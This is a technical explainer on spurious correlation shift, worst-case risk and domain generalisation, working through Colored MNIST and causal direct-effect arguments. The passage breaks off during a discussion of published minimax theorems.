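# Spurious correlation shift and worst-case risk in domain generalisation

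## Correlation shift and worst-case risk, defined on a small example

Correlation shift is a change between data sources in how often some incidental property of an input accompanies its label. It matters in machine learning because a classifier can come to depend on that property instead of what it was built to recognise, and it then fails when the property no longer accompanies the label. The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such photographs can classify nearly all of them correctly by the colour of the ground, without using the animal's shape. A network that does this will misclassify a cow on a sandy beach as a camel.

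The input, X, is the photograph, and the label, Y, is the name of the animal. A *domain*, often called an environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital's scans or, in this example, one country's photographs. The background is a *spurious attribute*, Z, meaning a property of the input that is correlated with the label in some domains but does not determine it, since a cow on sand is still a cow. The animal's shape is a *stable feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every domain under consideration. Stability depends on which domains are included, so a feature that is stable across ten hospitals may not be stable once an eleventh is added.

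The *risk* of a predictor $h$ in a domain $e$, written $R^e(h)$, is its average loss there. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the examples from all the training domains and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the pool. Suppose one country has 80% of its cows on grass and another has 90%. Cows and green are then strongly linked in the pool, and nothing in the ERM objective discourages a predictor from using that link.

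*Domain generalisation* is the task of training on several domains to predict well on a new domain that supplied no training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes it from domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled examples from the new domain. Because domain generalisation provides no such examples, any method must assume that some regularity carries over from the training domains, and methods differ in which regularity they assume.

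"Predict well" needs a yardstick. The one behind much of the theory is *worst-case risk*, the largest risk a predictor has in any domain of a stated set $\mathcal{E}$. The goal is then to find

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h} \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; R^e(h).$$

The inner maximum is a predictor's risk in the domain where it does worst, and the outer minimum is the lowest such risk among the predictors. A predictor that attains this minimum is *minimax optimal* among those compared. The learner cannot compute the maximum directly because the training domains are only some of the members of $\mathcal{E}$.

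Worst-case risk depends heavily on which domains are in $\mathcal{E}$, and the formula doesn't specify them. Arjovsky and colleagues use a broad set that includes hypothetical conditions as well as observed ones. In one worked example, it includes a domain where the attribute is fixed at one million regardless of the label, so a predictor that gives the attribute any weight has an enormous loss there. Someone who expects only modest variation between domains would choose a smaller set, and could get a different best predictor from the same formula. Minimising the average risk over domains instead makes sense if new domains are drawn at random and no single bad one would be a disaster.

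### Correlation shift and diversity shift

The formal definition compares a training domain S with a test domain T. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) state it in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, the two domains have equal label frequencies, $P_S(y) = P_T(y)$ for every label y, and they share the same labelling function. Correlation shift exists between them if there is an attribute Z for which

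$$\sum_{y} \int \left| P_S(z \mid y) - P_T(z \mid y) \right| dz \neq 0,$$

where z ranges only over values that occur in both domains. In the running example, cows might stand on grass in 90% of one country's pictures and in 10% of another's, while both countries have some grass and some sand. The two conditions on labels keep other kinds of change out. A country that merely has more camels fails the first condition, and a country whose annotators file llamas under "camel" fails the second. The restriction on z does less. If some cows now stand on snow, which no training picture showed, the sum skips snow itself but still registers the smaller share of cows left on grass or sand.

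Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, had already given a version that also measures how large the shift is. Writing p and q for the two domains' distributions, they define

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \, \sum_{y} \left| p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z) \right| dz,$$

again over shared values of z. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the square root stops attribute values that hardly ever occur from counting for much.

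The measure from *OoD-Bench* conditions on the attribute instead of the label. Li and colleagues describe their definition as consistent with it, which is nearly right. Suppose sand lies behind half the pictures in S and 80% of the pictures in T, for cows and camels alike. Then P(z|y) has changed, so there is a shift under the first definition. But the background carries no information about the animal in either domain and P(y|z) is unchanged, so the *OoD-Bench* measure is zero. The two agree whenever each attribute value has the same overall frequency in both domains, which is very nearly true in the numerical example below.

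Diversity shift, the other half of the scheme, occurs when the new domain contains attribute values that were absent from training. PACS, a common image benchmark, has four domains (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches), so a model tested on cartoons has seen none in training. Ye and colleagues measure this shift by adding up each domain's probability of values that occur only in that domain, then halving the total. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. Rotating the digits to new angles produces diversity shift, while changing the correlation between a digit's colour and its class produces correlation shift.

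Under correlation shift, the training data usually includes a few of the difficult cases, such as the 10% of cows that are not on grass in a country where 90% are. Under diversity shift, it includes none. Real data sets can contain both kinds of shift, though one kind dominated in most of those that Ye and colleagues measured. Diversity shift dominated in PACS and in Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs of wild animals, while correlation shift dominated in a modified version of CelebA, a collection of face photographs.

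Two older terms overlap with these. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of additive models, treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Label shift is a change in how common each label is. The definitions above assume there is no label shift, and reweighting the samples can remove it.

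### Colored MNIST

The cows and camels example includes no measurements, so researchers often use Colored MNIST when they need numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y, which the classifier has to predict.
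3. Copy y to a colour code z, then flip z with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.1 in one, 0.2 in another and 0.9 in the third.
4. Colour the digit red if z is 1 and green if z is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases in the three domains, which Li and colleagues call "+90%", "+80%" and "-90%". These names are a little loose, because with the two labels equally common, the correlation coefficients would be +0.8, +0.6 and -0.8. In the original experiment, the first two domains are used for training and the reversed one for testing.

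The example depends on step 2, which caps the accuracy of any rule based on shape at 75%. Colour is more accurate than that in the two training domains, so a network trained in the ordinary way picks colour. Step 2 also means that the final label is no longer a fixed function of the digit, so the phrase "same labelling function" fits only loosely. The *probability* of the label given the shape does stay fixed. Kaur and colleagues' definition likewise keeps the label's distribution given the stable features constant, while the attribute's distribution given the label changes.

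The probability of the label given the whole image, however, does change between domains. Take a green 3, whose shape and colour both point to label 0. In the +90% domain, both are right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and both are wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so the label is 0 in about 96% of cases. In the -90% domain, these probabilities are 0.075 and 0.225, so the label is 0 in only 25% of cases. The best prediction for the same image is thus 0 in the first domain and 1 in the second. Colored MNIST is therefore not a case of covariate shift, although *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant that is, in which a biased selection of images creates the link between colour and label.

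The two measures from *OoD-Bench* give the expected results on this example. Calculated by hand from the formula, the correlation shift between the +90% and -90% domains is 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because red and green occur in both. Ye and colleagues estimated the same quantities from the images, using a network trained to tell the domains apart, and got 0.67 and 0.00. When they instead made the test digits almost entirely blue, a colour absent from training, the estimates were 0.00 for correlation shift and 0.93 for diversity shift.

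The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two simple rules. The colour-only rule answers 1 for red and 0 for green. The shape-only rule identifies the digit, in this example without error, and answers with the digit's preliminary label. The comparison does not depend on handwriting, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaces the images with two binary features.

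| Rule | +90% domain | +80% domain | -90% domain | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The worst-case risk is 0.90 for the colour-only rule and 0.25 for the shape-only rule, which also has the lower average risk. A trained network can do as badly as the colour-only rule. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on the first two domains with ERM and chose among models using held-out data from those domains, accuracy in the third domain was 10.0%.

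Without the -90% domain, colour averages 85% over the two remaining domains and has a worst case of 80%, while the stable feature scores 75% on both measures. The worst-case criterion therefore favours the stable feature only if the set contains a domain in which colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. The correlation does not have to reverse fully, since a domain with 70% agreement would be enough, though the margin would be much smaller.

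Average accuracy penalises the colour-only rule less than worst-case accuracy does. Suppose a new domain is reversed with probability w, and otherwise equally likely to be either of the friendly kinds. The colour-only rule then has expected accuracy 85 - 75w, which is above 75 when w is below about 13%. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still choose different rules, because one cares about the worst domain and the other about the typical one, or because they disagree about whether a domain like the third column will ever occur.

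There are three possible positions here. The first is to remove the attribute's influence. Li and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, a model that learns only the label's direct effect on the input (the effect that does not pass through the attribute) has the smallest worst-case risk across correlation-shifted domains. The second is to train on everything. The main evidence for this is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no specialised method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about one percentage point on average across their seven data sets. The third is to limit the attribute's influence without removing it, giving colour as much weight as is safe across the plausible range of domains.

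## Why ordinary training comes to rely on the attribute

Ordinary training can come to rely on a spurious attribute for two reasons. Sometimes the attribute helps predict the label in the training domains, so the best predictor for those domains uses it. But networks also rely on an attribute when the stable feature alone would predict every label correctly, in which case the learning procedure must be the cause. A different loss function can reduce the reliance that comes from the learning procedure, but better optimisation will not stop a network from using an attribute that lowers its training loss.

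### The best predictor for the training data uses colour

When ERM pools equal amounts of data from the two training domains of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Once the label is fixed, errors in shape and errors in colour are independent, so the best predictor adds up the evidence from the two. The natural unit is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of label 1 divided by the probability of label 0:

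$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = \pm\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\;\pm\;\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = \pm\ln 3\;\pm\;\ln 5.67 \approx \pm 1.10 \pm 1.73.$$

The first term is for shape and the second for colour, and each is positive if its cue points to label 1. When the cues agree, the total has a magnitude of 2.83, so the predictor gives a probability of about 94% to the label they both suggest. When they disagree, the colour term is larger in magnitude by 0.64, so the predictor gives a probability of about 65% to the label that colour suggests. The predictor therefore chooses the same label as the colour-only rule on every image, and shape affects only its confidence.

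Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average, over examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. Cross-entropy therefore depends on the network's confidence, which accuracy ignores. The values below follow from the agreement rates above and are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Predictor | Cross-entropy, training pool | Cross-entropy, "-90%" domain |
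|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, weighted as above | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| Colour only | 0.42 | 1.72 |
| Shape only | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the reversed domain, the predictor that was best in training has twice the loss of guessing. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 67.5% of images where shape is right but colour misleads, with a loss of 1.06 nats each, and the 22.5% where both mislead, with a loss of 2.89 nats each. Choosing this predictor is still correct under ERM, which minimises training loss, because giving up colour would raise that loss from 0.35 to 0.56.

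The same thing happens with continuous data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give an example with a normally distributed label y, an attribute z centred on a·y, and two noisy inputs, one measuring y − z and the other y + z. The label cancels out of the difference when a = 1, so the sum is the useful input, but it cancels out of the sum when a = −1. They prove that the best predictor for a = 1 has a lower expected log-likelihood at a = −1 than a predictor that ignores the inputs.

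Trained networks behave roughly as the calculation implies. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, trained a standard image network on a version of Colored MNIST with an 80% correlation. ERM reached 38.2% accuracy on average and 30.9% in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and attribute. The images contained usable shape information, since a method that gives extra weight to groups with high loss reached 73.1% in its worst group.

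### Simplicity bias

This explanation fails when the stable feature is sufficient by itself. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, the background (land or water) is correlated with the type of bird, but the bird's body is enough to determine the label. In the usual CelebA task, the label is whether a person's hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which should add no information because the hair is visible. A predictor that used only the bird or only the hair would be optimal in training and under any correlation shift. Yet Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for ERM of 69.1% on Waterbirds and 62.6% on CelebA, against averages of 84.1% and 95.1%.

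One candidate explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form. When several features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest, and randomising the others made no difference. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and across optimisers, activation functions and types of regularisation. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

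A network that relies on simple features may still contain the complex ones, but only very faintly. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposes that simple features grow faster than the rest. To use the neglected features, a regression on the network's internal features would then have to give them weights about 50 times larger than those of a regularised regression.

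How much simpler or stronger does the attribute have to be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for an idealised model in which every example has the same feature strengths. Let α be the share of training examples in which attribute and label agree, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the attribute and the stable feature. The network at first learns the attribute faster if and only if

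$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

At 85% agreement the multiplier is 0.7, so the attribute has to be about 1.4 times as strong as the stable feature. When the condition holds, the loss on examples that contradict the correlation rises at the start of training, while the loss on the majority falls.

Learning the attribute first would do little harm if the network later corrected itself. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why the network fails to pick up the more predictive stable feature afterwards.

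*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a partial explanation. The label is the exclusive-or of two input bits, so neither bit is informative without the other, while a third bit agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples. The paper proves that a two-layer network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Both features grow from the beginning of training, but the third bit has a much larger head start. Once it gives confident correct answers on the majority, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the exclusive-or feature nearly stops growing. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, with about as much data as would be enough to learn the exclusive-or if the third bit were absent.

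The proof requires an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. In simulations with a fixed λ, 100 dimensions and a large enough minority, the network eventually learned the exclusive-or and classified both groups correctly, though it never fully forgot the third bit. Some neurons specialised in one feature and some in the other. In a simplified single-neuron version of the dynamics, the exclusive-or feature grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the attribute and about 0.09 when 1% do, so the network can still learn the exclusive-or when counterexamples are rare, but much more slowly.

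*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports no known generic solution to simplicity bias. Its method trains a network repeatedly, each time blocking the directions in weight space that earlier rounds relied on most. This uncovered more diverse features in a deliberately difficult test, but the paper leaves open whether the method scales to larger networks.

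### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation either, because the failure also occurs when the stable feature is just as simple as the attribute. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks that ought to be easy. The stable feature predicts the label perfectly with a linear boundary, and its distribution is the same in every domain. The attribute takes only two values, only partly predicts the label, and is independent of the stable feature given the label.

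The main argument concerns margins. Suppose the labels are +1 and -1, and a linear classifier computes a score from the stable features and the attribute. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear boundary separates the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses converges in direction to the *max-margin* classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

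In the simplest case, the stable feature equals the label and the attribute is a second coordinate. The data then occupy four points, one for each pairing of cow or camel with grass or sand, and the max-margin classifier ignores the attribute. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to make the classifier rely on the attribute, so real data must have some property that the four points lack. Nagarajan et al. found that on real images, fitting more examples requires larger weights, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases.

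Consider what this means for a data set with a large majority of cows on grass and camels on sand, and a small minority of the opposite pairings. Using shape alone, the classifier must fit all the examples, which takes a long weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$. It could instead let the background handle the majority and use shape to fit the minority, which takes a much shorter vector $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$. The second option needs less total weight, so the max-margin classifier gives the background some weight. The gap between the two lengths is the *geometric skew*. Writing r for $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\min}\rVert / \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and coding the attribute as ±1, the informal version of their theorem bounds the attribute's weight:

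$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If r is 0.01, the attribute's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the attribute then reduces the margin of a majority example by at least 1.6, so an example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. If r is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the attribute. To test this, the researchers fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and varied how often an added colour feature agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 100%. As the agreement rose, accuracy fell on test data with the correlation fully reversed.

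The *statistical skew* arises from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. On the four-point data, the attribute's weight should eventually become negligible, but early updates increase it in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which attribute and label agree. Later updates would undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the attribute's contribution relative to the stable feature's declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. A stronger correlation makes the relative contribution larger throughout training.

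Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with the attribute aligned with the label and one with it opposed, so that neither skew was present. They then duplicated the aligned copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it doesn't change the geometry. Networks trained on the duplicated set were still more vulnerable to changes in the attribute, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers also proved that removing both skews prevents the failure in linear models on these easy tasks. They don't claim this for deep networks on harder tasks, where they expect further causes.

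### Gradients and cross-entropy

The geometric argument used linear models with more parameters than training examples, and giving an attribute some weight does not always ruin accuracy. Puli and colleagues (2023) produced a more serious failure in a model with fewer parameters than training examples. Their inputs had 300 coordinates. One was the label itself, another was 10 times an attribute that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the agreement was 10%. The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set. The final training loss was about a billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

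This again happens because the max-margin solution minimises total weight. Because of the scaling, a weight of 0.1 on the attribute moves the score as much as a weight of 1 on the stable feature. The model therefore uses the attribute to classify the roughly 900 examples in which it agrees with the label. The attribute alone would misclassify the other 100, so the model fits them by memorising their noise. With hundreds of noise coordinates, it can do this with little effect on its answers for the majority. The memorised noise does not help on new data, where accuracy was about 90% when attribute and label agreed and about 30% when they did not. The researchers proved that the attribute outweighs the stable feature in this kind of solution if the minority is small enough and the scaling and number of dimensions are large enough.

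Their remedy changes the loss, not the data. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a margin grows, however large the margin already is, so a classifier can have huge margins on the majority and small ones on the minority. A classifier using a perfect stable feature can give every example the same margin, so they designed losses that start to rise again once a margin passes a threshold. In the linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, they proved that a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the stable feature.

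Four such losses also helped on realistic data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% under ERM to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These are averages of only two runs, and the ERM result on CelebA varied a lot, so the exact gains are unreliable. The evidence that the losses help is stronger, because all four beat ERM on every data set tested, including a collection of online comments. Since the training examples were unchanged, the learning procedure must account for some of the original failure.

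This also means that the results of ordinary training depend on its settings. In the same study, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers suggest that large values of both make optimisation less stable and so stop the margins from growing too far. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) likewise links large learning rates to less dependence on spurious attributes. Comparisons between ERM and specialised methods therefore depend on how carefully ERM was tuned.

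### A stronger correlation in training

All these accounts imply that reliance should increase with the strength of the correlation in training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, tested this on the detection of buses and trucks in road scenes. They built four data sets in which the share of white trucks was 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and also adjusted the colours of the buses. They tested each model on data with the same bias as its training set and then on the original, unbiased test set.

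As the share rose from its lowest to its highest level, the result for trucks on the biased tests improved by 4.2%. On the unbiased test, the mean average precision for trucks, a standard score that penalises missed objects and false detections, fell by 21%. Anyone looking only at the biased tests would have thought the model was improving. The experiment covers one pair of classes and four levels of bias, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also does not separate the two causes, because a stronger link between colour and class both makes colour more informative and leaves fewer counterexamples to learn from.

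### Why more data from the same domains is not a cure

Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, is a gap between performance on the training examples and on new examples from the same distribution. More data normally narrows it. The calculation for Colored MNIST has no such gap, because it used the exact probabilities, as if the training set were infinite. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that with enough data from one domain, ERM converges to the predictor with the lowest risk in that domain, which need not have the lowest worst-case risk. New Colored MNIST images from the two training domains would not expose the problem either, because the predictor is more accurate on them than the shape-only rule.

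The learning procedure can also favour the attribute without any memorisation, as it did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, which was trained on fresh examples at every step. More data supplies more counterexamples but does not change their proportion, which governs the statistical skew.

The failure in the 300-coordinate experiment is different because it involves overfitting. The model could rely on the attribute and still fit the training data only because it could memorise the exceptions. If the number of examples grew while the number of coordinates stayed fixed, memorising would become harder, and eventually the model could classify the exceptions correctly only by giving the stable feature more influence than the attribute. More data from the same domain should therefore help, provided the stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

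*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression to predict which feature a larger data set will favour. It scores each predictor by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to encode the labels given its predictions. The description has a fixed length, but the labels take more bits to encode as the number of examples grows. A larger data set therefore shifts the advantage from simple predictors to accurate ones, whether or not their accuracy will survive a change of domain.

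In tests of the theory on a variant of Colored MNIST, where colour was simple but digit shape was more predictive, networks switched from colour to shape as the data set grew. A further test added small watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn, because each domain had its own bank of patterns. Networks then relied on shape at intermediate data set sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. Across the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate predictor uses a separate set of features, whereas real networks blend them and switch gradually.

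More data does not stop a network from relying on colour in the original Colored MNIST, because colour is both easier to learn and more predictive than shape. Colour alone gives a training loss of 0.42 nats per example, against 0.56 for shape alone, so every additional example adds to colour's advantage. With enough data a network may learn to use both cues and reach a loss of 0.35, but dropping colour would then raise the loss.

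Data from a *different* domain can change the result. If a third of the training pool came from the "-90%" domain, colour would agree with the label in only 60% of the pool, and its log-odds would fall from 1.73 to 0.41, below shape's 1.10. The best predictor would follow shape whenever it disagreed with colour and would be 75% accurate in all three domains. But colour would still affect the predictor's confidence, and the predictor's cross-entropy in the "-90%" domain would be 0.70, slightly worse than guessing.

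## The case for learning only the direct effect

If colour agreed with the label in exactly 50% of the training pool, its log-odds would be zero and the best predictor would ignore it. This is an example of a *balanced distribution*, in which the label and attribute are independent and inputs arise from them as before. The main argument for removing the attribute's influence is that the best predictor for balanced data also has the smallest worst-case risk. This claim has a short proof when each feature of the input reflects either the label or the attribute, but not both. The claim can fail when a feature mixes the two, and something stricter than balancing is then necessary.

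### Two paths from label to image

Li and colleagues use a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how a photograph is produced. One arrow runs directly from the label Y to the image X, because the kind of animal determines the shape in the picture. A second path runs from Y through the background Z to X. The domain E has an arrow only to Z. The label has a *direct effect* on the image along the first path and an *indirect effect* along the second.

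The absence of arrows from E to X and Y does most of the work. It means that the joint distribution in domain e factorises as

$$P^e(x, y, z) = P(y)\,P^e(z \mid y)\,P(x \mid y, z),$$

and only the middle factor differs between domains. Countries may differ in how often cows stand on grass, but a cow on grass looks the same in all of them.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, defined the two effects formally in 2001. His definitions compare the picture that exists with pictures that might have existed. Let $Z_y$ be the background that would accompany animal y, let $X_{y,z}$ be the picture with animal y on background z, and let m be some numerical measurement of a picture, such as its average brightness. If the animal changes from y to y′, the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are

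$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X_{y', Z_y})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(X_{y, Z_y})\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X_{y, Z_{y'}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(X_{y, Z_y})\big].$$

The direct effect replaces the cow with a camel but keeps the background the cow would have had. The indirect effect keeps the cow and gives it the background a camel would have had. If no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, ordinary conditional averages are enough to calculate both:

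$$\text{NDE} = \sum_z \big(\mathbb{E}[m \mid y', z] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid y, z]\big) P(z \mid y), \qquad \text{NIE} = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[m \mid y, z]\,\big(P(z \mid y') - P(z \mid y)\big).$$

Suppose cow pictures have an average brightness of 100 on grass and 130 on sand, while camel pictures have an average of 110 on grass and 132 on sand. In a country where 90% of cows are on grass and 90% of camels are on sand, the indirect effect of changing cow to camel is +24. In a country where 90% of cows are on sand and 90% of camels are on grass, it is -24, and this instability causes the problem.

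But the direct effect also changes, from 9.2 in the first country to 2.8 in the second. Replacing a cow with a camel adds 10 units of brightness on grass but only 2 on sand, and Pearl's formula averages these differences over the backgrounds that cows have in that country. His direct effect is therefore the same in every domain only if changing the animal has the same effect against every background. The graph does guarantee that $P(x \mid y, z)$ stays fixed, and any proof has to rely on that.

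### The claim

Li and colleagues expect the direct effect to give the smallest worst-case risk. They reason that the direct path is stable, so a model that uses only this path will keep working when the domain changes. In the preprint, last revised in March 2023, they begin the claim with "We argue that" and support it with the graph and experiments, but no theorem. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they state the claim without those words and mention no proof.

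A proof that favours learning only the direct effect must show that no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk, as well as showing that the predictor is stable across domains. Always predicting 50% is also perfectly stable, but in Colored MNIST it has a higher loss than the shape-only predictor in every domain.

An older line of work in statistics made this connection for a different causal graph. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that a variable's relation to its direct causes stays the same when other parts of a system change. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this stability to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for every subset of the input variables whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all observed domains.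 It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

If the tests have a 5% error rate and the domains do not act on the label directly, the selected variables are all true causes with probability at least 95%. The method may miss many causes, though. For example, if the domains do not differ, even the empty subset should pass, and the method then selects nothing.

Bühlmann also showed that the causal coefficients solve a worst-case problem:

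$$\arg\min_b \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,|Y^e - X^e b|^2\,\big] = \text{the causal parameter}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every domain that leaves the label's own mechanism unchanged, however much the inputs change. In the simplest case, let $Y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where the noise ε is independent of the inputs. A predictor with coefficients b makes an error of $X(\beta - b) + \varepsilon$. If b equals β, the first term vanishes and the risk is the variance of ε in every domain. Otherwise, some domain in $\mathcal{F}$ has inputs spread out enough to make the first term arbitrarily large.

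In this setting the inputs cause the label, as when gene activity affects when a plant flowers, whereas in the graph for photographs the label causes the input. The claim about direct effects therefore needs its own proof.

### A proof for sets that contain a balanced domain

Let B be a balanced domain and let $f_B$ be the predictor with the lowest risk there. Suppose that B belongs to the set $\mathcal{E}$ and that $f_B$ has the same risk in every domain of the set. Then for any predictor f,

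$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f) \;\ge\; R^B(f) \;\ge\; R^B(f_B) \;=\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f_B).$$

The first step holds because the maximum is taken over a set of domains that includes B. The second holds because $f_B$ is the best predictor for B, and the last because $f_B$ has equal risk everywhere. No predictor can therefore have a smaller worst-case risk than $f_B$. This is a standard argument in statistical decision theory, and it works for any loss function and any form of competing predictor. It also works if $f_B$ has a *lower* risk in some of the other domains, because it only requires that $f_B$ does no worse elsewhere than in B.

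$f_B$ has the same risk in every domain if label frequencies are fixed and $f_B$ depends only on features whose distribution given the label is unaffected by the attribute. In Colored MNIST, $f_B$ is the shape-only predictor, whose cross-entropy is 0.56 nats in every domain. If a balanced domain is possible, a network of any size that uses colour has a worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.56 nats.

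None of the three original Colored MNIST domains is balanced, but the proof still applies because a balanced mixture of them can serve as B. In an equal mixture of the "+90%" and "-90%" domains, colour agrees with the label half the time. A predictor's risk on this mixture is the average of its risks in the two domains, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The shape-only predictor is therefore minimax optimal for the original three domains. If colour agreed with the label more than half the time in every domain, no mixture would be balanced, and a predictor that made limited use of colour could have a smaller worst-case risk than the shape-only predictor, as a later section explains.

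### The published theorems

Two papers prove related results without requiring equal risk. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) considers all domains that have the same $P(x \mid y, z)$ but may differ in how the attribute depends on the label. The loss is cross-entropy, and all m labels are equally common in the paper's balanced distribution. Theorem 2.4 has three main assumptions.

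- **Distinct images.** Apart from noise, different pairs of label and attribute produce different images. The label must therefore make a difference to the image that the attribute does not make by itself.
- **Separable features.** The label and the attribute can each be recovered from the image up to independent noise. It follows that under balance, once the image is known, learning the attribute tells one nothing more about the label.
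- **Diverse domains.** For every domain in which label and attribute are correlated, that domain's best predictor has a higher loss than random guessing in some other domain of the set.

The proof compares each predictor with random guessing, which has a cross-entropy of log m in every domain. Using separability, Wang and colleagues show that the loss of the balanced predictor in any domain e is

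$$L^e(f_B) = \log m - \mathbb{E}_{P^e(y,z)}\, \mathrm{KL}\big[P(x \mid y, z) \,\|\, P^B(x \mid z)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, so the balanced predictor is never worse than guessing. By the diversity assumption, the best predictor for any correlated domain is worse than guessing in some domain. The balanced predictor therefore has the smaller worst-case loss.

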